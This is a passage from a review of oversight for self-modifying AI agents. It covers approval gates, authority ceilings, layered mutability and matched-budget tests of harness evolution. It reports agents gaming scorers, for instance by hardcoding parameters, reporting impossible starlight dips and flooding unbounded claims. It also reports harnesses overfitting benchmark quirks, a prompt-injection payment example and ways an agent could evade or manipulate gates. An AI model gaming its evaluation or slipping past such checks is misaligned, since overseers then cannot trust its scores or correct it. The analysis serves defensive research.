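In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe an approval step they built for one kind of lasting change, the rules that an agent writes for itself. The agent proposes a rule, and software outside its reach decides whether to keep it. The model's weights stay the same, so an engineer can read every rule and undo it by deleting it. The process has four steps: Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate.

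1. After each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's progress and coherence from 0 to 1. A low score alone does not trigger anything, since a long task may simply be unfinished. The harness looks for a stall, meaning ten scored steps without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best score is still below 0.5, or for a fall of more than 0.15 from the best score.
2. The harness then checks whether the latest step used the right tool with the right arguments. If that score is also too low, or a direct test of the outcome fails, the harness saves the session as a case it can replay. Otherwise it only posts a warning, which the agent can read but which never counts as evidence for a rule.
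3. The agent reads the notice, inspects the record of what went wrong and writes a rule to prevent it.
4. The harness replays up to three past failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases, with the new rule in force. A protected case is a past session together with the measures on which it did well.

Let Δⱼ(s) be the change in case s's score on measure j when the harness replays it with the rule. The harness promotes the rule if

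Δ_target(s) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure case, and Δⱼ(s) > −0.05 for every replayed case and every measure.

The second condition overrides the first. Tayebati and colleagues give the example of a rule to check the target path before any destructive action. If the rule raises the target score by 0.30 and harms nothing else, the harness keeps it and records the case, the measure and the improvement that justified it. Even with the same gain, the harness retires the rule if it lowers the score on a protected case by more than 0.05.

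When a task cannot be replayed or the replay is inconclusive, the harness runs a forward trial over the next three sessions. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes less frequent by at least five percentage points. The trial has no protected cases, so a rule can pass while damaging something else. If there is no earlier record, the harness sets the previous failure rate at 100%, so one clean session out of three is enough to keep the rule.

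The harness must apply a rule during its trial to measure the rule's effect, so a bad rule can influence live work before the harness rejects it. As a further safeguard, the harness can replay all of its saved cases under the whole set of active rules, and the set fails if any score drops by 0.05 or more.

### What the harness rejected and what it missed

Tayebati and colleagues ran the same agents with and without the harness on office-app tasks, command-line tasks and customer-service dialogues. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. The comparison covered 16 pairs of runs, with four attempts at each task.

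Across the 16 runs with the harness, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness promoted 1,244 of them. It rejected 383 because of their replay results. Of those, 211 (55%) had helped with the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse. A system that kept every rule that helped with its original problem would have kept all 211.

That figure could be too high or too low as a measure of harmful rules. Agents vary from run to run, and one replay round can involve five cases and four measures, which gives up to 20 chances for a score to fall by 0.05 through luck. Tayebati and colleagues did not check whether repeating a replay would give the same result. On the other hand, two protected cases cover very little of what an agent does, so replay must also miss some harm. Only about 420 of the promotions, or one third, came from replay. The rest went through the forward trial,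 which does not test for collateral damage.

The average task-completion score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, by 0.004 to 0.146. Only two of the differences were statistically significant on their own. The clearest was on the office-app tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, where the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the gains were small, and the agents with the harness used more compute.

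The experiment also doesn't show that the gate produced the gains. Showing that would require comparing the gated system with one that accepts the same agents' rules immediately, which Tayebati and colleagues describe but did not run. The best available evidence on this point is still Wu and colleagues' terminal agent, which lost most of its improvement when they removed the gates.

Each rule had passed its own check, but the agent's performance still declined as rules accumulated. With GPT-5.6 Luna on the office-app tasks, the agent was 0.017 ahead of the version without the harness in the first quarter of the run and 0.016 behind in the last. Over the same period, its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have had too much to read. The check on the whole set could not detect the decline, because it replays only saved failures and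 looks for a large drop in a single case, while this decline consisted of small drops across many tasks.

All of this depends on the agent not trying to get around the gate. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent can write rules and act on them but cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the saved cases or the record of promotions. They state that the harness offers no defence against an agent that preserves a behaviour through another channel, manipulates the evaluator, or writes a rule whose harm the scores do not measure. Their scores cover task performance, so a rule that made the agent faster but more careless with customer data could pass.

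### Keeping the scoring out of reach

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a stricter separation. The genome is Ganesan's term for everything the agent may change about itself, such as its prompts, tools, skills and memory. The kernel holds the scoring programs, hidden tests, budget, gate and archive of earlier versions. The agent cannot write to the kernel and never sees the hidden tests.

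A separate agent proposes an edit to the genome, along with its evidence, the suspected cause of the problem and the improvements it expects. The kernel first checks that the edit touches at most 12 files and no kernel files. It then tests the new version on two groups of tasks, one of them held out. The edit passes if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, because a jump of that size may mean the agent has found a flaw in the scoring. The operator can restore any earlier version from the archive.

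These rules have barely been tested. During the reported work, the gate evaluated one change that the system wrote for itself, consisting of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs. The advice raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but it doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it. The starting genome therefore produced all of the system's discoveries, and no edit came close to the 0.3 limit. Evaluating the one change took 57 minutes and cost $8.22.

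There is more evidence on whether agents exploit a scoring program they cannot edit. They did so four times, usually within one round.

- In a contest to build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, an agent cut its count from five parameters to one in two and a half minutes. It had rewritten four of the parameters as constants in the code, which the scorer did not count.
- On a problem about quantum error-correcting codes, the scorer gave partial credit for near misses, and an unconfirmed larger code outscored a confirmed smaller one.
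- Agents searching telescope data for planets reported dips in starlight of 500% to 1,200%, although a planet cannot block more than all of a star's light.
- After Ganesan had tightened that scorer, an agent noted that two kinds of claim still had no upper limit and submitted 279 of them.

These agents exploited mistakes in the scoring rules without touching the kernel, and read-only storage does not fix such mistakes. Hidden tests gave no protection in the first two cases, because problems with an exact check use the same program for the hidden and public scores. The rule about gains above 0.3 did not apply either, since it covers edits to the genome, not solutions to problems. In two of the four cases, the agents had openly described the loophole in their notes or final message before Ganesan found it in the scores.

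Another error had the opposite effect. In a fully automatic run, one agent chose the problem of sorting 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible and wrote the scoring rules for it. It reversed the ends of the score range, so the best known solution, with 180 comparisons, scored 0.455, while a record-breaking one with 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel's validation and a separate auditing agent both passed the task. The agent that wrote the final report detected a discrepancy in the numbers but did not identify its cause. No agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, so the error did no damage, but the system would have discarded one.

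The same checks worked in another run. An agent had taken 215 as the record for a coding theory problem, but the auditing agent found a public solution with 223. Without that check, the system would probably have announced a known result as a discovery.

### Adding authority and taking it away

Scores measure how well an agent performs, not how much power it should have. Several designs therefore add a separate rule, under which no change or delegation can grant more authority than its parent had. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) writes the rule for a parent's delegation p and a child's delegation c as

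Perm(c) ⊆ Perm(p), Scope(c) ⊆ Scope(p), B(c) ≤ B_remaining(p), t_end(c) ≤ t_end(p).

The child agent can have only permissions that its parent has, and can use them only on data that the parent's permissions cover. It must stay within what remains of the parent's budget and finish no later than the parent's deadline. If it needs more, someone with independent authority has to issue a new grant. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend themselves, the software refuses a request that exceeds the limits instead of reducing it to fit. The top-level grant comes from a person, and no agent can write one.

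Zhang and Zhang extend the rule from an agent's children to its own later versions. When the user authorises the agent, the grant sets a ceiling B, the full set of effects the agent may ever have on the outside world. The agent's active authority at time t is

P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B,

which is whatever the agent or its harness proposes, minus anything outside the ceiling. The agent can give up authority at any time. To gain more within the ceiling, it must meet conditions set out in the grant, and only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. The grant also lists the kinds of change it survives, such as an update to memory. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action would be minor.

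In Zhang and Zhang's design, success at earlier tasks can never raise the ceiling on what an agent may do, because the agent often produces the evidence of that success itself. If passing tests earned it more access, an agent that could influence the tests would partly control its own access. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under this design, every effect stays within some ceiling that the user set. The proof requires a monitor that the agent can't alter, that sees every relevant action and that never underestimates what an action will do. It doesn't show that the action is what the user wanted, and they have not tested the design on real agents.

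Existing products follow the rule only in part. Claude Code, for instance, allows a subagent to have tools and permissions that its parent lacks. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined the coding agent OpenCode and found that child sessions cannot edit the to-do list or delegate further work, but they can still use the command line. Those started from the normal working mode can also edit files. One restricted type of OpenCode agent can read .env files, which often contain passwords, without asking permission, although the two main types have to ask.

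Taking tools away is usually treated as safe, and Betser and colleagues make this assumption explicit. If R(T) is the risk of giving an agent the set of tools T, then

T₁ ⊆ T₂ implies R(T₁) ≤ R(T₂).

On this assumption, software can remove tools without asking anyone, whereas adding one needs a reason. Before an agent goes into service, their system AgenTRIM works out which tools it really has by reading its code and running it. The system labels a tool high-risk if it makes lasting changes to the outside world, and low-risk if it only reads. At each step, it looks at which tools the agent proposes to use:

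- If all of them are low-risk, the agent keeps all of its low-risk tools.
- If all of them are high-risk, it gets only the ones it asked for.
- If the proposal mixes the two, it gets the low-risk tools and has to ask again for the others.

A separate judge then approves or blocks each high-risk call. The judge sees a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning, so an agent misled by a malicious document cannot pass on its bad arguments. In one example, a file contains hidden instructions to send money to an attacker. An ordinary agent sends the money, while AgenTRIM withholds the payment tool. But if an agent asks only for high-risk tools, the filter removes none of them and the judge becomes the main protection.

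Betser and colleagues report that few attacks succeeded and performance fell little on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions that contain attacks. Tasks took about 1.85 times as long, compared with three to nine times under two rival defences. They also recognise the opposite failure, in which an agent lacks a tool it needs to finish its task.

Their assumption about risk is reasonable for attacks, since an attacker can't misuse a tool that isn't there. It is weaker for accidents, because removing a means of checking is less safe than removing a permission to act. If the billing agent keeps write access but loses the tool for looking up charges, it may delete records it can no longer inspect. An agent that loses a file editor with safeguards but keeps the command line may edit files with a cruder command.

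The two rules give sensible results for the rest of the billing case. Suppose the company's grant allows the agent to read the logs and the billing database, and the agent starts with log search alone. Adding the database-query tool stays below the ceiling, so a gate could approve it automatically once the logs show that the job ran normally. Dropping log search needs no approval. Write access is above the ceiling, and the agent can't obtain it by gathering more evidence or by starting a subagent that has it. An engineer has to issue a new grant, and in doing so decides whether the agent's job now includes repairing the fault as well as explaining it.

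### When reviewers watch the wrong layer

An approval requirement only helps if it covers the part of the agent that changes. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a long-lived agent into five layers: the model's original training, its later training for safety and helpfulness, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. People can easily read and restore the written description. They can also read the memory, but they can't easily predict how a stored note will affect later decisions. Changes to the weights are even harder to interpret.

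Tallam argues that oversight fails when reviewers watch a shallower layer than the one that changed. They may conclude that the agent is the same because its description is unchanged, even though its memory now leads it to act differently. Restoring the description after a problem may not help, because the agent keeps the memories it accumulated under the altered version. Reviewers therefore have to check as often as the deepest changing layer changes, and they can infer little from an approval at deployment about an agent that has been learning for months.

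A small experiment illustrates the problem. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini began with a description that told it to be careful and to admit uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description without clearing the memory. Another model scored how strongly the answers to five tasks showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so the share of the shift that remained was

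(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The exact figure means little because the experiment used only five tasks and one model. The stored memories were also records of what users wanted, so an agent that kept giving brief answers was arguably doing its job. A larger follow-up with two other small models compared the texts directly, without a judge, and gave ratios of 0.78 and 0.80. But its memory consisted of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, and it did not test a version with the memory cleared so, as Tallam acknowledges, almost any extra text might have changed the answers by a similar amount. The experiments support the modest claim that restoring one file does not necessarily restore an agent's behaviour.

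The Infinity Machine puts the agent's memory behind the same approval gate as its prompts and tools. The Self-Healing Harness controls written rules and assumes that the agent doesn't preserve behaviour elsewhere. If an agent with that harness also had an ordinary memory, it could save a rejected rule as a note to itself and use it later, without intending to evade the gate.

### Delay, approval fatigue and harm outside the tests

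Gates make runs slower and more expensive. With the Self-Healing Harness, runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent had to wait for its scores after each turn, and total spending rose by 72%. A company might accept that for an overnight report but not for an agent that talks to customers.

Human approval has a different drawback. Zhang and Zhang warn that narrow permissions lead to repeated requests for confirmation, and that people tire of them. Someone who has already approved dozens of requests is unlikely to read the next one closely. Broad permissions avoid the interruptions but give later versions of the agent more access than they need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging authorization systems on wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks they stop.

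One way to reduce the work of reviewing changes is to send a person only the suspicious ones. The Infinity Machine does this with gains above 0.3, but a harmful change with a small gain would not reach a person. Another way is to make each request easier to judge. *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition* (Garralda-Barrio, 2026) proposes recording, for every change, which component it alters, which failure it targets, what it should improve, what must stay the same, which test could prove it wrong and when to reverse it. In the billing case, a request to "allow write access" would become a request to delete 14 listed charges, leave all others alone and stop if the new total does not match the ledger. An engineer could check that in a few minutes. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether people make better decisions with this information.

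Careful approval of changes does not solve the problem of cases that the tests leave out. Suppose the billing agent proposes a rule to treat two identical charges on the same night as duplicates. The rule would repair every past failure in the replay set. It would fail the tests only if a protected case included a customer who really had bought the same thing twice. The Self-Healing Harness replays at most two protected cases and does not select them for their similarity to the rule. Tayebati and colleagues suggest choosing the most relevant cases instead, but they have not yet tried it.

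## Does changing the configuration make agents more reliable?

Suppose a company lets its billing agent revise its own harness for a month, and the share of practice jobs it gets right rises from 60% to 70%. The score may have risen because the new harness is better. It may also have risen because the agent now works longer on each job, which the company could have arranged without changing the harness, or because the harness now contains facts about those particular jobs that will be useless next month. Most published reports of such gains don't identify the cause.

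### Matched budgets and held-out tasks

Take 100 jobs. The original agent always solves 50 of them, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 30 one time in three. One attempt at every job therefore solves, on average,

50 + 30 × 1/3 = 60.

An optimiser now runs the agent on all 100 jobs five times, edits the harness after each round, and ends with a version that solves 70. That looks like a gain of ten. But the search used five attempts at every job and learned each time which ones had passed. With the same attempts and the same information, the original harness would solve about

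50 + 30 × (1 − (2/3)⁵) ≈ 76.

On a matched budget, where both methods get the same computing effort and the same feedback, editing the harness loses by six.

This comparison is unfair to the edited harness in one respect, because retrying takes five attempts on every future job, while a good edit takes five rounds only once. The edited harness is therefore worth testing again, on 100 jobs that weren't used in the search. If the old harness solves 60 of these and the new one 61, nine of the ten points gained earlier came from fitting the first 100 jobs. If the new one solves 70, the company has a better agent at the same running cost, and the edited harness's loss to five retries matters much less.

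### Repeated attempts against edited harnesses

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They gave four methods five attempts per task and the same starting harness, which had only a command line.

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
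- Sequential refinement also keeps the harness fixed, but each new attempt starts from a summary of the last.
- Harness evolution edits one harness for all the tasks after each round. For this they used an existing system, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), and switched off the part that looks up harnesses already tuned to the benchmark.
- Harness scaling edits the harness separately for each task, between attempts at that task.

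The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column, the agent never learns whether an attempt passed. In the second, it does, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes.

| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
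| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without test results, evolving a shared harness did slightly worse than leaving it unchanged, mainly because GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With test results, harness evolution gained eleven points over a single attempt, but plain retries gained more. Most of the eleven points came from having five attempts, since harness evolution raised the average score for a single attempt only from 67.6% to 69.7%.

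Harness scaling, which edits the harness for one task at a time, did about as well as retrying. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten attempts with Opus 4.6, it tied with parallel sampling when test results weren't available and finished about a point ahead of sequential refinement when they were. The evidence suggests that harness evolution isn't better than retrying, but it doesn't show that every kind of harness editing is worse.

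The held-out test used 45 tasks to evolve a harness, ten more to choose the best version and the remaining 34 to score it. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the harness was evolved. A test with 34 tasks could easily miss a real gain of two or three points, but a real gain of ten points should have raised the score at least somewhat.

The edits were sensible. One recorded which version of a proof assistant a build needed, after the agent had wasted time on the wrong one. Another told the agent to back up a damaged database before opening it, because opening it had destroyed the evidence. But each of these facts applies to a single task, and a competent agent can often rediscover it within one attempt. The tasks that needed hard reasoning stayed unsolved. Wang and colleagues also suspect that a harness can add little on Terminal-Bench, since a command line and a short prompt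 are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve at all.

### Games whose rules the agent has to discover

The same study found the opposite in games. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small visual worlds without telling it the rules or even the goal. Each completed level earns

min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²),

so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit.

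Wang and colleagues ran three versions of VISTA, a harness built for these games, on the 25 public games, with up to 2,000 actions per game.

| What the agent could change while playing | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the harness, only its approach to the game | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its notes, tools, skills and automatic triggers | 77.5 | 38.2 |

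With both models, agents scored about 80% higher with full freedom than with the fixed harness. With Claude, the score rose on 19 of the 25 games and fell on four. Much of the gain came from tools. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen, and with notes alone it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions. On average, the agents wrote 11 tools per game with Claude and 20 with GPT, and ran each about ten times. They almost never wrote automatic triggers.

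The gain was smaller on EdgeBench's games, which include dungeon exploration and running a theme park. The agents started from Claude Code or Codex and had 12 hours per game. A version that revised its harness every three submissions, or every two hours if that came sooner, beat the fixed one by 13.3% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4, or about 11% on average. Nearly three quarters of GPT-5.4's gain came from the theme park.

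The game results bear most directly on change during a task. On Terminal-Bench, the harness changed between attempts and the agent then restarted the task. In the games, the agent changes its tools during play, in response to what it has just seen, and continues with the new ones. The objection that the results won't transfer is much weaker here, because the purpose is to fit the harness to this one task.

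The 80% figure still needs some discounting. The scoring squares efficiency, which exaggerates differences. The number of levels completed rose by about 37% with each model, from 4.5 to 6.2 per game with Claude and from 3.5 to 4.8 with GPT. The matched budget on ARC-AGI-3 also covered only actions in the game. Thinking and running analysis tools didn't count towards it, so the agents that wrote tools may have used more computing for each move. EdgeBench matched elapsed time, which is closer to a real budget, and its gains were far smaller, though the games differ too much to attribute this to the budget alone. VISTA already gets perfect scores on all 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0, which leaves no room to measure this benefit there with a current model.

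Games also give an agent constant feedback on its progress. The billing agent may get no feedback until an accountant checks the total. In that case, its situation is closer to the first column of the Terminal-Bench table, where editing a shared harness without test results slightly hurt performance.

### Splitting a gain into its sources

A matched budget shows whether an edited harness beats retries. It doesn't show what is inside the gain. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide it up by building two extra harnesses. One is the starting harness H₀ with as much computing as the evolved harness Ĥ uses, for example ten attempts and a majority vote. The other is Ĥ with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled. If S is the score on the tasks used in the search, then

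T = S(H₀ with extra computing) − S(H₀),

O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥ without shortcuts),

G = S(Ĥ without shortcuts) − S(H₀ with extra computing).

T is the part of the gain that computing alone would have produced, O is the part that comes from overfitting, and G is the rest. To measure O, an AI agent looks for shortcuts and a person checks the ones it proposes. They will miss some, so O is a minimum and G is the maximum possible real improvement.

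Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of three frameworks that edit harnesses (Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE), 11 models and four benchmarks. The gain was statistically significant in 21 combinations. Across those 21, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%, which leaves at most 32% for better design. These averages differ greatly between benchmarks.

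| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied ideas) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The headline 54% reflects the choice of benchmarks as much as harness editing, because 13 of the 21 cases come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, which both contain patterns that a harness can exploit. On LiveMath, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search included an option stating that one of the other answers is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That option was right all 21 times, and all three frameworks learned to pick it. On ALFWorld, the harness for a 0.8-billion-parameter model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100%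 success without calling the model. It had become an ordinary program with a table of where 47 household objects are usually kept.

Held-out tasks didn't expose either trick, because they were built the same way as the old ones. On LiveMath's held-out questions, the smallest model's harness correctly answered all 53 that contained the magic option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. The ALFWorld harnesses also scored almost perfectly on new games. Although held-out tests catch agents that have memorised particular tasks, they can miss agents that have learned the task writers' quirks.

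The remainder is only an upper limit on real improvement, even in the SWE-bench row, where the results look much better and the task, fixing bugs, is closer to what companies want from agents. In two of the five SWE-bench cases, the method counted the entire gain as possible real improvement, but the evolved harness did worse than the starting one on held-out bugs. Outside ALFWorld, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the gain during the search in 13 of 15 cases. Choosing the final harness on a separate validation set helped in 10 of 16 cases and hurt in 6.

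### Gains that survived new tasks

Some systems do improve on tasks they have never seen. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, kept separate training and test sets for seven benchmarks and edited the harness around a fixed model, Qwen3.6-27B. Before a change gets a full trial, it has to pass a screening on a sample of training tasks. The software checks that the new code actually ran, then computes

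z = (average gain per task) / (σ / √n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gains and n the number of tasks. The change goes forward only if the gain is positive and z is at least 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance.

| Held-out tasks (% solved) | Original, one attempt | Evolved, one attempt | Original, any of three | Evolved, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.1 | 45.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
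| LiveCode (programming) | 58.1 | 71.8 | 66.7 | 79.5 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 54.3 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 16.9 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 49.2 |
| GDPval (office work) | 43.7 | 52.9 | 58.6 | 67.2 |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 41.3 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 47.4 | 52.6 | 61.5 | 69.2 |

Six of the seven single-attempt gains were significant. The exception was SWE-bench, which had only 26 test tasks. These gains conflict with the flat held-out score that Wang and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Qwen3.6-27B's failures on several of the benchmarks were mostly empty turns after overlong reasoning, which the evolved harness recovered from. A model with one frequent, repairable fault has more to gain from its harness than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 had on Terminal-Bench.

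Luo and colleagues control for memorised tasks and luck, but not fully for the amount of computing used. They compared HarnessBank with two rival ways of editing harnesses on roughly similar search budgets, but not with retrying tasks using the original harness. Their figures allow a rough check. Three attempts with the original harness, using a perfect judge to pick the best, beat one attempt with the evolved harness on five of the seven benchmarks. With three attempts each, the evolved harness won on all seven. The edits therefore provide a benefit that retries don't, unless each attempt with the evolved harness uses much more computing, which this comparison doesn't rule out.

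*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains, averaging about 17 points over four benchmarks. The system evolves the harness of Monet, a Salesforce agent, and keeps the model fixed, so a better model can't explain the gains. Nearly three quarters of the average comes from one benchmark, WebArena-Infinity, where Monet rose from 43.5% to 93.0% on 1,260 browser tasks after practising only on synthetic ones. This is impressive transfer, but Monet was a coding agent that had only just acquired a browser, and an existing browser harness, Browser Use, already scored 86.1% with the same model. Most of the 49.5-point gain therefore brought Monet up to a standard that human engineers had already reached.

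The other three results are more modest. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Monet rose from 75.5% to 83.2%, but the search had used the same 89 tasks. On TerminalWorld, another set of command-line tasks, the score on the training sample rose from about 50% to 100%, but on 41 held-out tasks the agent solved 28, up from 25. A difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly half the time (p = 0.45). On SWE-bench Verified, the harness evolved for Terminal-Bench scored 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for a reference harness, but the comparison didn't include the harness Monet started from.

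Zhang and colleagues argue that the Terminal-Bench gain comes from the harness rather than from extra computing, because the agent spent more effort only where it was useful. It used about four times as many tokens as before on the six tasks it newly solved, and almost the same number of turns on tasks it could already solve. A harness that directs effort this way is valuable, but it still uses extra computing, and without a comparison with retries we can't tell how many of the six tasks a second attempt would have solved. Zhang and colleagues also list the original agent at the model's default effort setting and the evolved one at high effort, so the two may not have been tested under equal conditions.

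### Writing a good change and benefiting from one

*HarnessX* improved 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 points on average, and reports that the weakest models gained most. This is clear on ALFWorld and GAIA, but on the shopping benchmark WebShop the weakest model gained least. The gains are based on the best score from up to 15 rounds, measured on the same tasks that guided the edits, so they include some luck and possibly some overfitting. The largest gain, Qwen3.5-9B's 44 points, was on ALFWorld, where Ding and colleagues found an evolved harness that worked without a model. *HarnessX* may have found something better, but its experiment doesn't show whether it did.

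A combined score also does not separate the ability to write a useful change to the harness from the ability to make use of that change. The same model can do both jobs, or a different model can do each. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately by pairing different writer models with different user models. They scored each task before the writer saw it, so the harness could not contain an answer saved from that task.

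The choice of model to write the changes made little difference, which fits what Shah and Kathrotia report about diagnosis. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst of seven models differed by at most 3.1 points. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, ranked first on SkillsBench, a test of following stored procedures, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, the two models wrote essentially the same instructions. If this holds generally, a company gains little by paying for a frontier model to write the changes.

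Who used the changes mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, the models in the middle gained most.

| Model doing the task | Starting score (%) | Best gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 |

The pattern is less clear on SkillsBench, where the weakest and strongest models both gained 5.8 points. Each figure is also the best of three pairings, which slightly inflates them all.

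Lin and colleagues convincingly explain why weak models often gain so little. Qwen3-32B loaded a stored procedure in only 25% of its SkillsBench runs, against 96% for Opus 4.6. When Qwen did load one, it followed the procedure 14% of the time, according to a judge model, against 76% for Opus. Qwen's score for following the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

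This may explain why *HarnessX* could help a small model so much. Its edits include code that runs whether or not the model follows instructions, while the edits in Lin and colleagues' experiments were mostly procedures that the model had to find and follow. Shah and Kathrotia saw the same contrast between written rules and code. An agent that reconfigures itself may write an excellent plan and later stop following it.

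A change also has to suit the model that uses it. Luo and colleagues moved a harness evolved for Qwen3.6-27B on mathematics to a larger Qwen model that also tended to overthink, and that model's score rose by 11.0 points. The same harness lowered the score of Gemini 3 Flash, which thought too little, by 1.5 points. A setting that made Gemini think more raised its score by 15.3 points, but adding that setting to the larger Qwen model's evolved harness lowered the Qwen model's score by 15.7 points.

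### ToolSelf and AOrchestra under the same tests

The risk of overfitting is fairly low for ToolSelf and AOrchestra. Neither used an automatic search to find a harness that scored well on the test tasks, and ToolSelf was trained on other questions. Benchmark quirks could still have influenced the people who wrote the prompts.

The larger problem is that ToolSelf used about three times as many tokens as the fixed agent on GAIA. A fair comparison would give the fixed agent about three attempts at each question and have it choose an answer without seeing the solution, but Zhou and colleagues didn't run one. They also didn't include a control agent that keeps the same tools throughout but works through sub-goals and takes notes. The game results are some independent evidence that tools can matter, since agents that could write their own did far better than agents with notes alone. But ToolSelf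 chooses from six existing tools rather than writing new ones.

The evaluation of AOrchestra comes closer to matching budgets, because Ruan and colleagues also gave the competing agents three runs per task. But the orchestrator may delegate up to ten times, and AOrchestra costs eleven times as much as a simple agent on GAIA, so three runs cover only part of the difference. Ruan and colleagues did not test a simple agent that refines its own answer until it has spent as much money as AOrchestra. Refining a single answer this way was the hardest method to beat on Terminal-Bench when test results were available.

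### Solving more tasks, or solving them every time

Reliability also means getting the same job right repeatedly, and average scores say little about that. Imagine two billing agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One always fails on the same fifth of jobs, so staff know which ones to check. The other has an 80% chance on any job, and the probability that it gets five nights in a row right is

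0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Some common scoring methods hide a loss of consistency. *HarnessX* counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the task is 1 − (1 − p)². When p drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent fails four times as often, but this score falls only from 0.99 to 0.84. The system's gate rejects edits that make a solved task fail both attempts, so it can accept a series of edits that each make the agent slightly less reliable. With GPT-5.4 on GAIA, the score fell from 73.8% after four rounds to 49.5% by the fifteenth. On a set of telephone-support dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose to 100% and then fell to 94.7% over five rounds of added reminders. The sixth reminder conflicted with the earlier ones and lowered the score to 80.7%.

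Keeping several harnesses and sending each task to the one with the best record prevented the collapse on GAIA, and the final score was 87.4%. But the system chose harnesses using earlier results on the same tasks, so this is better evidence about stability than about performance on new tasks.

HarnessBank's figures are more encouraging. An agent that solves some tasks only some of the time will score higher when one success in three attempts is enough than it does on an average single attempt. The gap between those two scores narrowed on five of the seven benchmarks, from 26 points to 19 on AppWorld for example, which suggests that the edits made the agent more consistent on some tasks. The gap widened on web research and bug-fixing. Wu and colleagues' undivided editing also made the agent less consistent, as it solved more tasks at least once but fewer all three times.

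Scores vary between runs of the same agent. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements in which they differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified. Live-SWE-agent's gains of three to five points on that benchmark fall within this range, although all four of its models improved. The published results for ToolSelf, AOrchestra and the games are averages, single runs and best scores. None of them include the share of tasks the agent solves on every run, which is the figure a company that uses an agent for a nightly report would want.

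## Does an agent stay safe after its configuration changes?

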